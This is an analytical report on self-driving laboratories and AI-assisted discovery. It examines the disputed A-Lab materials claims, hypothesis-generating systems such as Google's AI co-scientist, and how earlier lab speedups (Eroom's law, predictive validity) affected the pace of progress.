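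Seventeen targets failed. For 11 of them, the reaction was too slow. Chemists usually fix this by heating the sample longer or at a higher temperature, or by regrinding and reheating it, but the A-Lab's software couldn't order any of these steps. People obtained two more targets by regrinding the failed samples by hand and heating them at higher temperatures. People also chose the targets, loaded the ingredients, cleaned the x-ray sample holders and dealt with breakdowns.

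### Reading an x-ray pattern automatically

Most of the dispute about the A-Lab is over how it identified what it had made. A crystal's regularly spaced atoms scatter x-rays into peaks at particular angles, and the pattern of peaks can be used to identify the crystal, somewhat like a fingerprint. A mixture of crystals gives overlapping patterns, which are harder to read.

The A-Lab used two programs. The first was a neural network, which the team trained on simulated patterns for known crystals containing the target's elements and for the target's own predicted structure. The network made 100 guesses per sample, each with a random half of its connections switched off. It took the most common guess as its answer and the share of guesses that agreed as its confidence.

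The second program carried out Rietveld refinement, a standard technique that adjusts a model of the crystals in the sample, including their dimensions and proportions, until the pattern calculated from the model matches the measured one. If the target made up more than half of the sample, the A-Lab counted a success and stopped working on that target. It therefore also stopped when the software misidentified a sample as the target.

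#### The re-analysis

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, objected within days of publication. He, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and their colleagues then examined all 43 claimed products (the original 41 and the two that needed human help). They concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) that none was new.

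They looked most closely at the 36 samples that the A-Lab paper had classed as full successes, and found at least one of four errors in 35 of them:

- in 24, the predicted crystal was an ordered version of a known disordered compound, and nothing in the data showed the order;
- in 18, the calculated pattern fitted the measured one very badly, sometimes missing large peaks;
- in 8, the team had fitted the data with a different structure from the one they had predicted;
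- in 3, the identification was right but the compound was already in the database of known structures.

The difference between ordered and disordered crystals matters most here. In some crystals, two metals can occupy the same kind of position. Each metal has its own positions if the crystal is ordered, and the two are mixed at random if it is disordered. Databases such as the Materials Project contain only ordered crystals, because disorder is hard to calculate. A laboratory that makes the disordered version has usually made a material that chemists already know.

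Mg₃NiO₄ is a clear case. The predicted crystal has magnesium and nickel in separate positions, which should produce an extra x-ray peak at about 21°, but that peak is missing from the A-Lab's data. The rest of the pattern matches a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for years. Mg₃NiO₄ was one of the two samples that people had rescued by regrinding, and the other was already known.

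Five of the other products contain lead and antimony. Leeman and colleagues think they are disordered compounds first reported in the 1980s and related to the pigment Naples yellow. For one of them, the ordered and disordered versions have almost identical x-ray patterns because tin and antimony scatter x-rays almost equally, so even a perfect reading of the pattern couldn't have shown which version the lab had made.

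The re-analysis used data traced from published graphs, and the group says its fits could be improved. Its finding that the evidence didn't support 41 new materials is stronger than its identification of any one sample.

Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University, explained to Chemistry World (2024) why the problem is worse for solids like these than for molecules. Changing a molecular compound's composition changes its crystal structure in an obvious way, but an inorganic solid can often keep the same structure when some of its atoms are replaced with others. A new composition can therefore look like a new compound when it is only a variant of an old one.

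#### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the compounds. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, the data supported the claim that the samples contained the right ingredients. An ordered crystal and its disordered version contain the same ingredients, so this doesn't settle whether the samples were ordered. Ceder accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

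*Nature* published an *Author Correction* more than two years after the paper. In it, Szymanski and colleagues say they called the materials novel because the prediction platform hadn't encountered them before, and that chemists may already have known some of them. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and refined the remaining 40 claimed successes again by hand. They confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive.

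| Source | Targets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2023 | 58 | 41 made, described as new |
| Leeman and colleagues, 2024 | 58 | 43 products examined, none new |
| Corrected paper | 57 | 36 made, 4 inconclusive, 17 not made |

The 36 samples in the corrected count are not the same set as the 36 in Leeman's list of errors, which includes the compound that the correction removed. A one-line summary on the PubMed Central copy of the corrected paper still gives 41 out of 58, so people will probably keep citing the old number.

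The correction and the critique contradict each other less than the table suggests. Szymanski and colleagues count a target as made if the sample contains an ordered or partly disordered version of it. Leeman and colleagues ask whether the laboratory made a material that nobody had made before. The A-Lab succeeded 63% of the time by the first definition, which is good for a robot working with powders, but a forecast of faster discovery needs the second definition.

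### Faster making and slower checking

*Probabilistic Phase Labeling and Lattice Refinement for Autonomous Material Research* (2023) warned that analysis becomes the bottleneck in automated synthesis unless it is as fast as the synthesis. The A-Lab's analysis was fast enough but unreliable, so the delay moved to the people who had to check it.

Suppose a chemist needs one day to check each of the 40 claimed successes. The 17-day campaign and 40 days of checking then take 57 days in total. If the robots worked ten times faster, the project would still take 41.7 days, a speedup of less than 1.4. If the robots' speed stayed the same but the identification software became reliable enough that a chemist had to check only one claim in ten, the project would take 21 days, a speedup of 2.7. With these numbers, better identification shortens the project far more than faster synthesis does.

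Checking by hand happens outside the loop, so unreliable identification lowers the loop share in Amdahl's law. An uncaught error is worse, since other groups may spend time trying to use a material that doesn't exist. Outside chemists found the problem with the A-Lab's results within days, but the official count took more than two years to change. Journal procedure and disagreement probably account for much of that time.

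Laboratories can build the checks into the loop. Leeman and colleagues argue that software should check whether known compounds fit the data as well as the target does, or better. *Dara* (2025) presents a program that automatically tests several explanations of an x-ray pattern. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review, recommends a second, independent type of measurement and separate counts of the compounds a laboratory has attempted, reported and confirmed. The corrected A-Lab paper suggests adding electron microscopy and mass spectrometry. Each extra instrument gives the robots another station to serve and lengthens each round, so the loop's measured speed would fall even though the project as a whole would go faster.

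### Predicted crystals and crystals that exist

The execution gap is clearest in the number of predicted crystals. GNoME, a Google DeepMind project, predicted up to 2.2 million new stable crystals, and other databases each list around 100,000 predicted stable compounds. The A-Lab attempted 57 targets in 17 days, about 3.4 a day. At that rate, one such laboratory would need about 80 years for 100,000 compounds and about 1,800 for 2.2 million. Many laboratories could share the work, but they would also have to identify what they had made.

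In these databases, a crystal counts as stable if no combination of other compounds with the same atoms has a lower calculated energy. The calculation describes an ordered crystal at absolute zero, but a real sample forms in a furnace or from a melt, where the atoms may mix or separate into compounds that form more easily.

Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tested how often predicted crystal structures form in practice. They chose 34 three-element compounds from three databases, melted the elements together with an electric arc, then heated many of the samples for a week at 1,000 °C. They counted a compound as a success only if the predicted ordered crystal formed and nobody had reported the compound before, and three met both conditions. A fourth sample had an unreported structure, but it wasn't the predicted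 one.

Of the others, ten formed disordered versions of the predicted crystal and eleven separated into mixtures of other compounds. The rest were known compounds, close relatives of known compounds, or samples the team couldn't identify. Di Gianluca and colleagues also collected the results of earlier tests.

| Predictions tested | Tried | New compounds that formed as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| One family of compounds with 18 valence electrons | 16 | 15 |
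| Sulfides and selenides in systems with no known three-element compounds | 15 | 0 |
| Database targets tested by Prein's group | 16 | At most 1 (7 formed, and the group says 6 were already known) |
| The A-Lab's targets | 57 | 36 by the laboratory's own definition, none according to Leeman |
| Arc-melted compounds from three databases | 34 | 3 |

Success rates range from 0 to 94%, so nobody can estimate how many GNoME crystals are real by multiplying 2.2 million by a typical rate. The highest rate came from a family of compounds that chemists already understood well, which may explain it. The low rates don't prove that the predicted crystals can't exist, since another synthesis method might produce them. Any count of GNoME crystals made so far would also depend on whether it included disordered versions. Leeman and colleagues found the same problem with disorder in a small part of the GNoME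 database.

Some failures are easy to avoid. Di Gianluca and colleagues used a model that estimates, from a compound's formula alone, the probability that it is disordered. The three new compounds had probabilities of 0.18 to 0.20, while most of the samples that came out disordered were above 0.5. Screening out compounds with high probabilities would save furnace time without any change to the robots. It would still miss some failures, since several compounds with probabilities below 0.05 broke up into known compounds.

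Other fields have the same backlog. In an article from Washington University in St. Louis, the chemist Zhiling Zheng describes an AI system that picked out ten promising materials for harvesting water from air. The evidence that they perform better comes from simulations. Zheng says most bench chemists are more interested in making materials than in predicting them.

### Laboratories that handle more kinds of sample

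The A-Lab provides some of the evidence that loops can handle a growing range of samples. A later study, *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026), used it to heat pairs of powders and find the temperature at which they start to react. Of 1,035 samples, the robots failed to recover 26 as powder, and the team dropped nine more because the x-ray analysis was poor, leaving 1,000 usable results (97%).

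The study also used x-rays for an easier task. Telling whether two known powders have reacted is usually simpler than telling whether the product is a crystal that nobody has seen before. The furnaces still limited the experiments. The team rounded each baking temperature to the nearest 100 °C so that samples could share a furnace. The experiments could therefore measure onset temperatures only at roughly that resolution.

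Laboratories that work with liquids are getting faster and covering more recipes. NC State's *Self-Driving Chemistry Lab Discovers Catalysts That Can Switch Products on Demand* (2026) announces a system that can search hundreds of catalyst recipes and reaction conditions by itself. PoLARIS, a self-driving laboratory described in *Nature Communications* in May 2026, ran 120 nanocrystal experiments in 12 hours. Calculating a speedup from that rate would require timing a chemist on the same experiments. PoLARIS is better evidence of speed than of range, because nanocrystals were already among the easiest samples for a loop.

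AutoDNA (2026) is better evidence of range, because its loop includes slow biochemical work. One cycle of writing DNA and reading it back takes about 200 hours, with people restocking the supplies. A laboratory running the cycles one after another could complete about 44 a year, so choosing experiments well matters more than in a fast loop. Avoiding ten nanocrystal experiments at PoLARIS's rate saves an hour, while avoiding ten AutoDNA cycles saves about 83 days. The 200-hour figure comes without a comparison to manual work, so it doesn't show how much time the automation saves. Even if it saves none, a machine that runs overnight with occasional restocking frees people for other work, such as checking the results.

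## Choosing the question, the search space and the test

Before a self-driving laboratory runs its first experiment, people choose the question, the property to improve, the ingredients and settings the laboratory may try, and the measurement used to judge success. The table lists these choices for three campaigns.

| Choice | Nanocrystal for a display | Crossed barrel | A-Lab powders |
|---|---|---|---|
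| Question | Which recipe is brightest? | Which design is toughest? | Which predicted compounds can robots make? |
| Property | Share of absorbed photons re-emitted | Energy absorbed before failure | Share of the sample that is the target |
| What the loop may vary | Temperature, ingredient ratio, time | Number, radius, thickness and twist of the columns | Ingredients and baking temperature |
| What counts as success | A detector reading above the target | A better crushing result than the grid's | Software matches the x-ray pattern to the target |

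The test in the last row is always a substitute for what people want to know. A display maker wants to know whether a crystal will stay bright for years, but the detector measures a fresh one. The A-Lab dispute was mostly about the test, because an x-ray match wasn't enough to show that a compound was new.

People also decide what the instruments record. Maffettone, Friederich and colleagues (2023), in *What is missing in autonomous discovery*, point out that a laboratory may not record the humidity of the room or the batch number of an ingredient until a researcher notices that it matters. Until then, an optimiser treats the effect of humidity as random noise, and it can't add a humidity sensor. Some discoveries may depend on much deeper insights, but even a modest one like this can save a failing campaign.

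### Why benchmarks miss these choices

An acceleration factor compares two strategies that share a search space, a target and a measurement. A good or bad choice of any of these affects both strategies, so the factor can't measure the value of that choice.

In the nanocrystal campaign, where one recipe in 100 was bright enough, the loop needed 23 experiments and random choice needed 69. Suppose another chemist suspects that a different solvent would help, and one in ten recipes with that solvent reaches the same brightness. Picking at random, she has an even chance of success after seven experiments. That is about a third as many as the loop needed, because her choice of solvent made random search about ten times faster.

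No benchmark inside either search space would measure that gain. Her choice could lower the reported acceleration factor, which tends to fall when the target is easier. A group that chooses its search space well may therefore report a lower acceleration factor than a group that chooses badly.

Benchmarks of language models often have the same limit. In *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?*, Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared five reasoning models as optimisers on two problems, one with seven adjustable conditions and the other, an experiment that uses light to produce hydrogen, with ten. The results can show which model searches well among those ten conditions, but not whether any model would have chosen them.

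To measure the earlier choices, researchers would have to give people and machines the same broad goal and budget, let each side choose its own search space, and compare what they achieve. They would also have to repeat the comparison over many goals, since one lucky choice could decide a single trial. Such comparisons are hard to find. Maffettone and colleagues want self-driving laboratories to form and test hypotheses as well as search for the best recipe, and several systems now attempt this.

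### The yeast system at Chalmers

The most fully documented attempt comes from Ross King's group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, which studies baker's yeast. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates hypotheses, designs experiments to test them and runs most of the laboratory work.

The hypotheses come from logic and statistics rather than from a language model. The team collected about 60,000 facts about yeast genes, chemicals and traits from public databases. A program searched them for patterns and found 735 rules, each describing a group of yeast strains that share some trait, such as low resistance to lithium. A regression then linked the rules to the amounts of amino acids in strains that each lacked one gene. This gave 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids. One is that strains with low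 resistance to lithium tend to contain little arginine, so adding arginine should help yeast survive lithium.

The language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, designed the experiments. One agent wrote several plans for each hypothesis, a second picked the best, and a third turned it into instructions for the robots. The robots grew yeast for 20 hours with a harmful chemical and different doses of the amino acid, and measured its growth and the contents of its cells. Each test included a different amino acid as a control, to check whether the effect was specific to the one being tested.

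The system first tested the highest-weighted hypotheses for five amino acids. Including a follow-up and one hypothesis that it checked against existing data, the study reports nine results. In six of them, the amino acid or related compound clearly changed the yeast's resistance, and three of those changes were in the predicted direction. Random guessing would predict the direction equally well on average, though six results are too few to show that the system is no better than chance. Only one hypothesis, about arginine and caffeine, correctly predicted both that the compound would build up inside the cells and how it would affect resistance.

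The wrong predictions were still useful. Glutamate affected yeast under formic acid stress in the opposite direction to the prediction, and the control had a much larger effect than glutamate. The system fitted a model to the chemical measurements from that experiment and ranked the compounds associated with better growth. It then tested aminoadipate, the highest-ranked compound in stock, and each extra millimole per litre raised growth under formic acid by about 7%. Brunnsåker and colleagues say nobody had shown this before, but they warn that aminoadipate and formic acid are each highly toxic to yeast, which may distort the result.

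In this follow-up, the software chose a new compound to study based on the result of an earlier experiment, which an optimiser with a fixed list of conditions can't do. Its choice was still limited to compounds the laboratory had in stock and to hypotheses that paired a compound with a source of stress.

People prepared stock solutions, moved some plates, carried files between machines that weren't on a network, and checked each plan for safety. According to the study, the system needs no intellectual input from people "beyond defining the framework's scope and limitations". That exception includes most of the choices in the first table. King told The Brighter Side of News, in *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*, that people remain essential for "defining research priorities". The study includes no timings of biologists on the same problem, so it gives no speedup.

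The team found that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, sometimes confused the direction of an effect in hypotheses that combined several conditions. Newer models may do better, but they would not by themselves improve the ranking of the hypotheses, which the regression produced.

### Google's AI co-scientist

Google's AI co-scientist starts from a research goal that a scientist writes in ordinary language. Several agents built on the Gemini 2.0 model propose hypotheses, criticise them, and rank them in a tournament. Google published the system's main results in *Nature* in May 2026.

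In one test, scientists asked the system for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. The scientists reviewed the system's candidates and chose which to test. Some of the drugs inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. According to a Nature Asia press summary, the treatments would still need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment.

In another test, Gary Peltz of Stanford University asked the system for new ways to treat liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in the liver. Drugs aimed at some of its suggested targets reduced scarring in small clusters of human liver cells, called organoids. Peltz told PsyPost, in *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, that he had "carefully prepared" the prompt. In it he specified the area to search, chemical changes that affect gene activity without altering the DNA sequence,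 and the method, his own organoids. Peltz therefore chose the question, the search space and the test, and the system chose candidates within those limits.

#### The bacterial tails

The best-known result concerns how certain pieces of bacterial DNA, called cf-PICIs, spread between species. These elements can build a virus-like shell for their own DNA but not the tail that a virus uses to enter a cell. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London spent years working out how cf-PICIs reach so many kinds of bacteria. They found that the elements take tails from many different viruses, and each type of tail lets them enter different hosts.

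Before publishing this finding, the team gave the AI co-scientist the question. Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding. The team's paper on the test, *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, reports that some of the other four leading hypotheses opened new lines of research in their laboratories.

How impressive this is depends on how much of the hypothesis was already in the literature. BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years* reports that the team had neither published nor shared it. But a reader comment under Slashdot's *Google's AI Co-Scientist Solved a 10-Year Superbug Problem in Two Days* quotes New Scientist as reporting that the team had published a related paper in 2023. That paper described the elements stealing virus tails, and the AI co-scientist had access to it.

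Both accounts can be right. In 2023 the researchers thought an element could only take tails from a virus infecting the same cell, but they later discovered that it can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. The system may have reached the right answer because it overlooked this supposed limit, which had held the researchers back. Penadés said everything was already published "in different bits" and the system put the bits together. This is useful, since most hypotheses combine known facts, but it is a smaller achievement than finding an idea that the literature doesn't point to.

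The question also gave the system some help, because it asked how cf-PICIs spread between species, and people first had to discover that they do.

The team's ten years included experiments, and the AI took only two days because it did none, so the ratio of about 1,800 between the two times overstates the speedup. If the team had received the hypothesis at the start and then needed two years to confirm it, the project would have been five times faster. Penadés could recognise the correct answer quickly only because his team had already done the experiments.

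A single success also doesn't give a success rate. To estimate one, researchers would need to take a set of questions with unpublished answers and count how often the top hypothesis was right. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026), a review article that has not yet been peer-reviewed, describes the whole cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal".

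### Robin and the cell-free protein search

Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, covers more of that cycle. According to *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), its agents search the literature, suggest experiments, interpret the results and update the hypotheses. Its main application was dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping the cells behind the retina to clear away debris. People ran the experiments, and after several rounds Robin picked out ripasudil, a drug that doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

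Clinical Laboratory International (2026) notes that both Robin's candidate, ripasudil, and Google's leukaemia drugs have passed tests in cells. Clinical trials must determine whether ripasudil helps patients with the disease, and Robin can't shorten those trials. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* warns that people can mistake a hypothesis that is ready to test for a broader discovery.

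In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a project that connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory. They asked GPT-5 to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell extract and chemicals, without living cells. Over six rounds, GPT-5 proposed mixtures and the robots tested more than 36,000 of them. The companies reported a cost 40% below the best earlier result for one test protein, which is easy to measure because it glows.

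People chose the method, the protein and the goal of lowering the cost, so the project is closer to a very large campaign than to Robin's work. GPT-5 could, however, use its general knowledge of chemistry to decide which ingredients to try. A mixture that makes the glowing protein cheaply may not make a medically useful one cheaply.

Some materials laboratories have also begun to use AI to propose hypotheses. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes a search for solids that conduct lithium ions. One agent looks for abnormal results and proposes explanations and new experiments, while two others look for patterns in the accumulated data. The agents' conclusions determine which experimental settings the laboratory tries next, but a person still has to provide the equipment and choose the kind of material.

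#### Learning from results or from the literature

A system that proposes good experiments may be learning from each result or relying on its training data. Gupta, Hartford and Liu, in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, tested this by shuffling the results given to open-source language models, so that each experiment had the wrong outcome. This did not make the models' choices worse, which suggests that the models were not using the results. Conventional optimisers consistently did better than the models.

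*Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (2026) found the opposite in 800 runs of a search for treatments that visibly change cells. An agent that received feedback made 53.4% more discoveries than one that relied on its training alone. The two studies used different models and tasks, and the newer result may reflect better models. The difference matters for forecasts because an agent that only recalls the literature will do well on well-studied topics and badly on new ones, while an agent that learns from results could keep improving beyond what the literature covers.

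### Cheap hypotheses and the queue for tests

Google DeepMind (2026) calls the search for the right idea "a significant bottleneck". Coley, with the execution gap in mind, thinks chemistry has no shortage of ideas. Both may be right about their own fields. A biologist with thousands of papers on one disease may not know which connection to pursue, while a chemist with a list of 10,000 promising molecules mainly needs a way to make them.

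In the yeast system, testing is the slower part. Each hypothesis needed its own plate and 20 hours of growth, so testing all 1,933 one after another would take about 4.4 years, not counting preparation or chemical analysis. Growing many plates in an incubator at once would be faster, but a 15-minute safety check of every plan would still take one person about 12 weeks. Brunnsåker and colleagues conclude that scaling up will require strict selection of hypotheses.

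A long list of hypotheses does no harm if the laboratory tests only the best ones, so the value of easily generated hypotheses depends on how well somebody can rank them. Suppose that in each round of a project, a team spends one month reading and thinking to form a hypothesis, then five months testing it. If one hypothesis in five is right, the project takes five rounds on average, or 30 months.

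| What AI changes | Months per round | Hypotheses that are right | Average project | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 1 in 5 | 30 months | 1 |
| Ideas take no time | 5 | 1 in 5 | 25 months | 1.2 |
| Ideas take no time and are better | 5 | 1 in 2 | 10 months | 3 |
| Ideas take no time but are worse | 5 | 1 in 8 | 40 months | 0.75 |

Generating ideas faster, without improving them, speeds up the project only by the factor of 1.2 that Amdahl's law predicts. Better ideas speed it up much more because they reduce the amount of testing, as better candidates did in the durability-testing example. If the ideas get worse, the project can become slower than before. With these numbers, it takes as long as before when one hypothesis in six is right.

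The evidence so far doesn't show which row applies. The AI co-scientist's top hypothesis was right in the bacterial case, but about half of the yeast system's clear results were the opposite of what it had predicted. The calculation also assumes that the team would eventually have thought of the right hypothesis. If the team never would have, a system that suggests the hypothesis turns a failed project into a successful one, and a speedup can't measure that gain.

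### Predictive validity

A project can also waste time on candidates that do well in the laboratory but badly afterwards. Coley notes that the top-scoring molecules from AI often underperform when chemists make them. Predictive validity is how well a laboratory test's ranking of candidates agrees with their ranking in real use. Researchers usually express it as a correlation, which is 0 if the two rankings are unrelated and 1 if they always agree.

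Scannell and Bosley (2016) studied the importance of a test's ability to predict clinical outcomes in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, partly to explain why drug discovery had become more expensive while screening became faster. In their model, when good candidates are rare, a change of 0.1 in the correlation between test results and clinical outcomes can offset a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of candidates a laboratory can test.

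To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a paint maker is searching among recipes that last 8 years outdoors on average, with a standard deviation of one year. Waiting that long for each result is impractical, so the laboratory puts samples under a strong lamp for a week and scores the damage. The correlation between the lamp score and outdoor lifetime is 0.40.

If the lamp scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 recipes will score 2.51 standard deviations above the average, on average over many such searches. The best of 10,000 will score 3.85. Only part of a high score carries over to real use, and for two bell-shaped quantities that part equals the correlation:

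expected real advantage = correlation × expected best test score

With 100 recipes, the winner's expected real advantage is 0.40 × 2.51, or 1.0 standard deviation, so the winner should last about 9 years. With 10,000 recipes, the advantage is 0.40 × 3.85, or 1.54 standard deviations, so the winner should last about 9.5 years, only half a year longer for a hundred times as much testing.

The laboratory could get the same half year by improving the lamp test. Raising the test's correlation from 0.40 to 0.61 gives an expected real advantage of 0.61 × 2.51 = 1.53 standard deviations with only 100 recipes. The table gives the expected advantage for other combinations of correlation and number of recipes.

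| Candidates tested | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.1 |

Testing 10 recipes with a very good test works nearly as well as testing 1,000 with a poor one. If the paint maker needs a winner that should last 10 years, 100 recipes are enough when the test has a correlation of 0.8, but it takes about 2 million when the correlation is 0.40.

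The formula also explains some of the disappointment with AI's top-scoring molecules. The best of 10,000 paints has a test score of 3.85 but an expected real advantage of 1.54, even though nobody made a mistake. Its high score comes partly from quality and partly from luck in the test, and that luck doesn't make the paint perform better on a roof.

Maffettone and colleagues mention that higher throughput can make this worse, because laboratories often run more experiments by shrinking the samples, and tiny samples may be less relevant to manufacturing. If a hundredfold rise in throughput lowered the correlation from 0.40 to less than 0.26, the laboratory would pick worse paints than before.

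#### Where the arithmetic fails

The bell curve is the most important assumption. Suppose instead that one recipe in 5,000 forms a protective layer and lasts 30 years, while all the others last about 8, and that the lamp test reliably detects the layer. A search of 100 recipes has a 2% chance of including a 30-year recipe, and a search of 10,000 has an 86% chance. In that case, raising throughput helps far more than improving the test. Amodei's forecast depends on major discoveries, which may be more like the 30-year paint than like the best recipe from a bell curve.

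The correlation may also be weaker among the highest scores than across all candidates. A paint could score highest under the lamp because it resists heat, which has little to do with resisting rain and frost. The harder a laboratory searches for high scores, the more such paints it finds. A loop is especially prone to this because it moves towards whatever raises the score, so its top-scoring paints may do worse in use than the formula predicts.

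The formula treats the candidates as independent draws from one pool. A loop or a good chemist can improve the pool by proposing better recipes, a gain the table omits. But software that proposes 10,000 slight variations on one recipe has tested far fewer than 10,000 independent candidates.

A laboratory can also sometimes use its extra tests to improve validity, by repeating measurements. If the correlation is 0.40 only because each lamp test is noisy, testing every recipe four times and averaging the scores raises it to 0.66. Four tests on each of 100 recipes, 400 in all, would then find a slightly better paint than one test on each of 10,000. If the correlation is low because lamps damage paint differently from weather, averaging won't help, and somebody has to design another test.

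The arithmetic doesn't include the effort of that design work. Buying more robots may be easier than finding a test with a correlation of 0.61, particularly for a poorly understood disease. The correlation can also be hard to measure. The paint maker would have to put a range of recipes outdoors, including some that did badly under the lamp, and wait about ten years to compare the two rankings. Most companies put only the winners into real use, so they have little evidence of how good the test was.

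## What earlier laboratory speedups did to the pace of progress

Drug companies adopted much faster laboratory tools decades before self-driving laboratories existed, so their history is a test of Amdahl's law. Under that law, making one step faster while the rest stay the same may speed up the whole process only slightly, but it can't slow it down. Yet for sixty years, while their tools improved enormously, drug companies got fewer and fewer new drugs for their money.

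### Eroom's law

The first human genome took more than ten years and $3 billion to sequence. By 2016, according to *Managing risks in drug discovery*, sequencing one took a few days and about $1,000, a three-million-fold fall in cost. Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* lists other techniques that companies adopted, or that became far cheaper, between 1950 and 2010. They include computer-aided drug design, x-ray crystallography (which reveals the shapes of proteins) and high-throughput screening, in which machines test large collections of compounds against a target.

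Over the same sixty years, the number of new drugs that the FDA approved per billion dollars of industry research spending, adjusted for inflation, halved every nine years, falling about a hundredfold in total. Jack Scannell and his colleagues named this trend Eroom's law in 2012. The name reverses the spelling of Moore in Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

The number of new drugs per year stayed at roughly 20 to 30 until about 2010, even though tools became much better and far more was spent per drug. The forecasts of compressed progress are about years, not dollars, so the steady number of new drugs matters more to them than the rise in spending. Jones's model, in which a laboratory spends its savings on the slow tasks, would have predicted an increase in new drugs per year.

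The number of approvals is a crude measure of progress because it counts a drug that transforms treatment the same as one that offers a marginal gain, and because an approval today requires more evidence than one did in the 1960s. But the industry's profits also fell relative to its research spending. They were about twice as large as research spending in the early 1960s and smaller than it by the time of Scannell's essay, so companies can't keep making up for lower productivity by raising their budgets.

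The 2012 paper proposed four causes. Scannell told Lubroth, in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, that they are still broadly right for the years up to 2010:

- "Better than the Beatles": a new drug has to beat all the old ones, most of which are now cheap generics. Generics made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and now make up more than 90%, so companies move to diseases that earlier research failed to treat.
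- The cautious regulator: each drug scandal tightens the rules, and they rarely loosen again. Scannell would now rename this cause, since regulators reflect what society expects and few people would want to return to the way doctors experimented on patients in the 1950s.
- Throwing money at it: research used to be so profitable that companies answered most problems with more staff and bigger budgets.
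- The bias towards basic research and brute force: companies overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve a compound's chances in people.

Generics, regulation and overspending make a drug more expensive to develop without making any laboratory tool slower. They explain how the total cost could rise while part of the process got much better. Amdahl's law can't represent them because it holds everything outside the fast step constant.

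#### Faster tests that predicted less

Brute force has the most direct bearing on self-driving laboratories. In the 1960s, James Black and his colleagues developed beta-blockers, a class of heart drug, by testing compounds on living tissue, which Scannell recalls was a piece of beating guinea pig heart. In the early 1970s, chemists working on drugs to reduce stomach acid did some of their testing in live animals, where one experiment could measure the acid, how the body handled the drug, and its side effects. Each round was slow and expensive and covered very few compounds, but it was unusually informative.

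By the 1990s, the standard method was to pick a single protein, screen for the compounds that bound to it most strongly, and leave tests in more realistic biology until later. This method was easier to scale and got through far more compounds per day than earlier ones. But the compounds it produced bound strongly and did badly in other respects, and by the time realistic tests revealed the problem, chemists often couldn't fix it.

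A loop that maximises one number can fail in the same way. Scannell thinks some of the first AI drug companies did, because they chose tests that were easy to automate, regardless of predictive validity. He says feeding AI with data from poor biological models "increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second".

#### After 2010

Output per dollar stopped declining around 2010. Scannell described a modest upturn in his essay, and more recently he told Lubroth that the series had "bumped around flat". Even a flat series is an improvement, because output per dollar would have fallen about another threefold by 2025 if it had kept halving every nine years.

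Other measures also look better. *The endless frontier?*, an analysis of more than 50,000 drug projects from 1990 to 2017, found that failure rates had been falling in every clinical phase and that companies were identifying failures sooner. The FDA approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, compared with an average of 38 a year since 2007. But half of the 46 were for rare diseases (those affecting fewer than 200,000 people in the United States), and Scannell notes that the number of eligible patients per new drug has fallen. Progress per patient has therefore improved less than the number of drugs.

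Scannell attributes the upturn partly to genetics. Modern genetic methods make it easier to find patients whose disease has the same cause. If that cause is one faulty gene, researchers can often build a laboratory test that predicts fairly well what will happen in patients. The same methods have helped much less with common diseases, in which single genes matter less. Cheap sequencing therefore seems to have helped mainly where it led to a better test, and some of the benefit came only after decades of decline.

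The recovery in profits is weaker evidence. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* puts the expected return on research at large drug companies at 4.3% in 2023 and 7.0% in 2025. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* calculates that without one group of obesity and diabetes drugs, the 2025 figure would be 2.9%, down from 3.8% the year before. Returns also depend on prices and market size, so they can rise when research hasn't become faster.

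### What counts as ordinary progress

Progress has required more and more effort outside medicine too. Scannell and Benjamin Jones, whose model this report uses, both cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues, as evidence of declining research productivity, which is the growth that a given amount of research effort yields. If growth holds steady while effort rises by 4% a year, research productivity halves about every 18 years. Productivity in drug research fell faster, halving every nine years, so the spending needed for each drug rose by about 8% a year.

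A forecast multiple is measured against ordinary progress, which already includes the effects of constantly improving tools such as sequencing machines, screening robots and computers. A self-driving laboratory that needs a sixth of the experiments may simply be the next such tool a field needs to keep its pace from dropping. For a multiple of 10, AI would have to do considerably more for research than those earlier tools did.

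Scannell considers many of the new AI tools for drug research extremely useful, but likewise asks why they should raise net productivity when DNA sequencing, protein crystallography and genetically modified laboratory animals did not.

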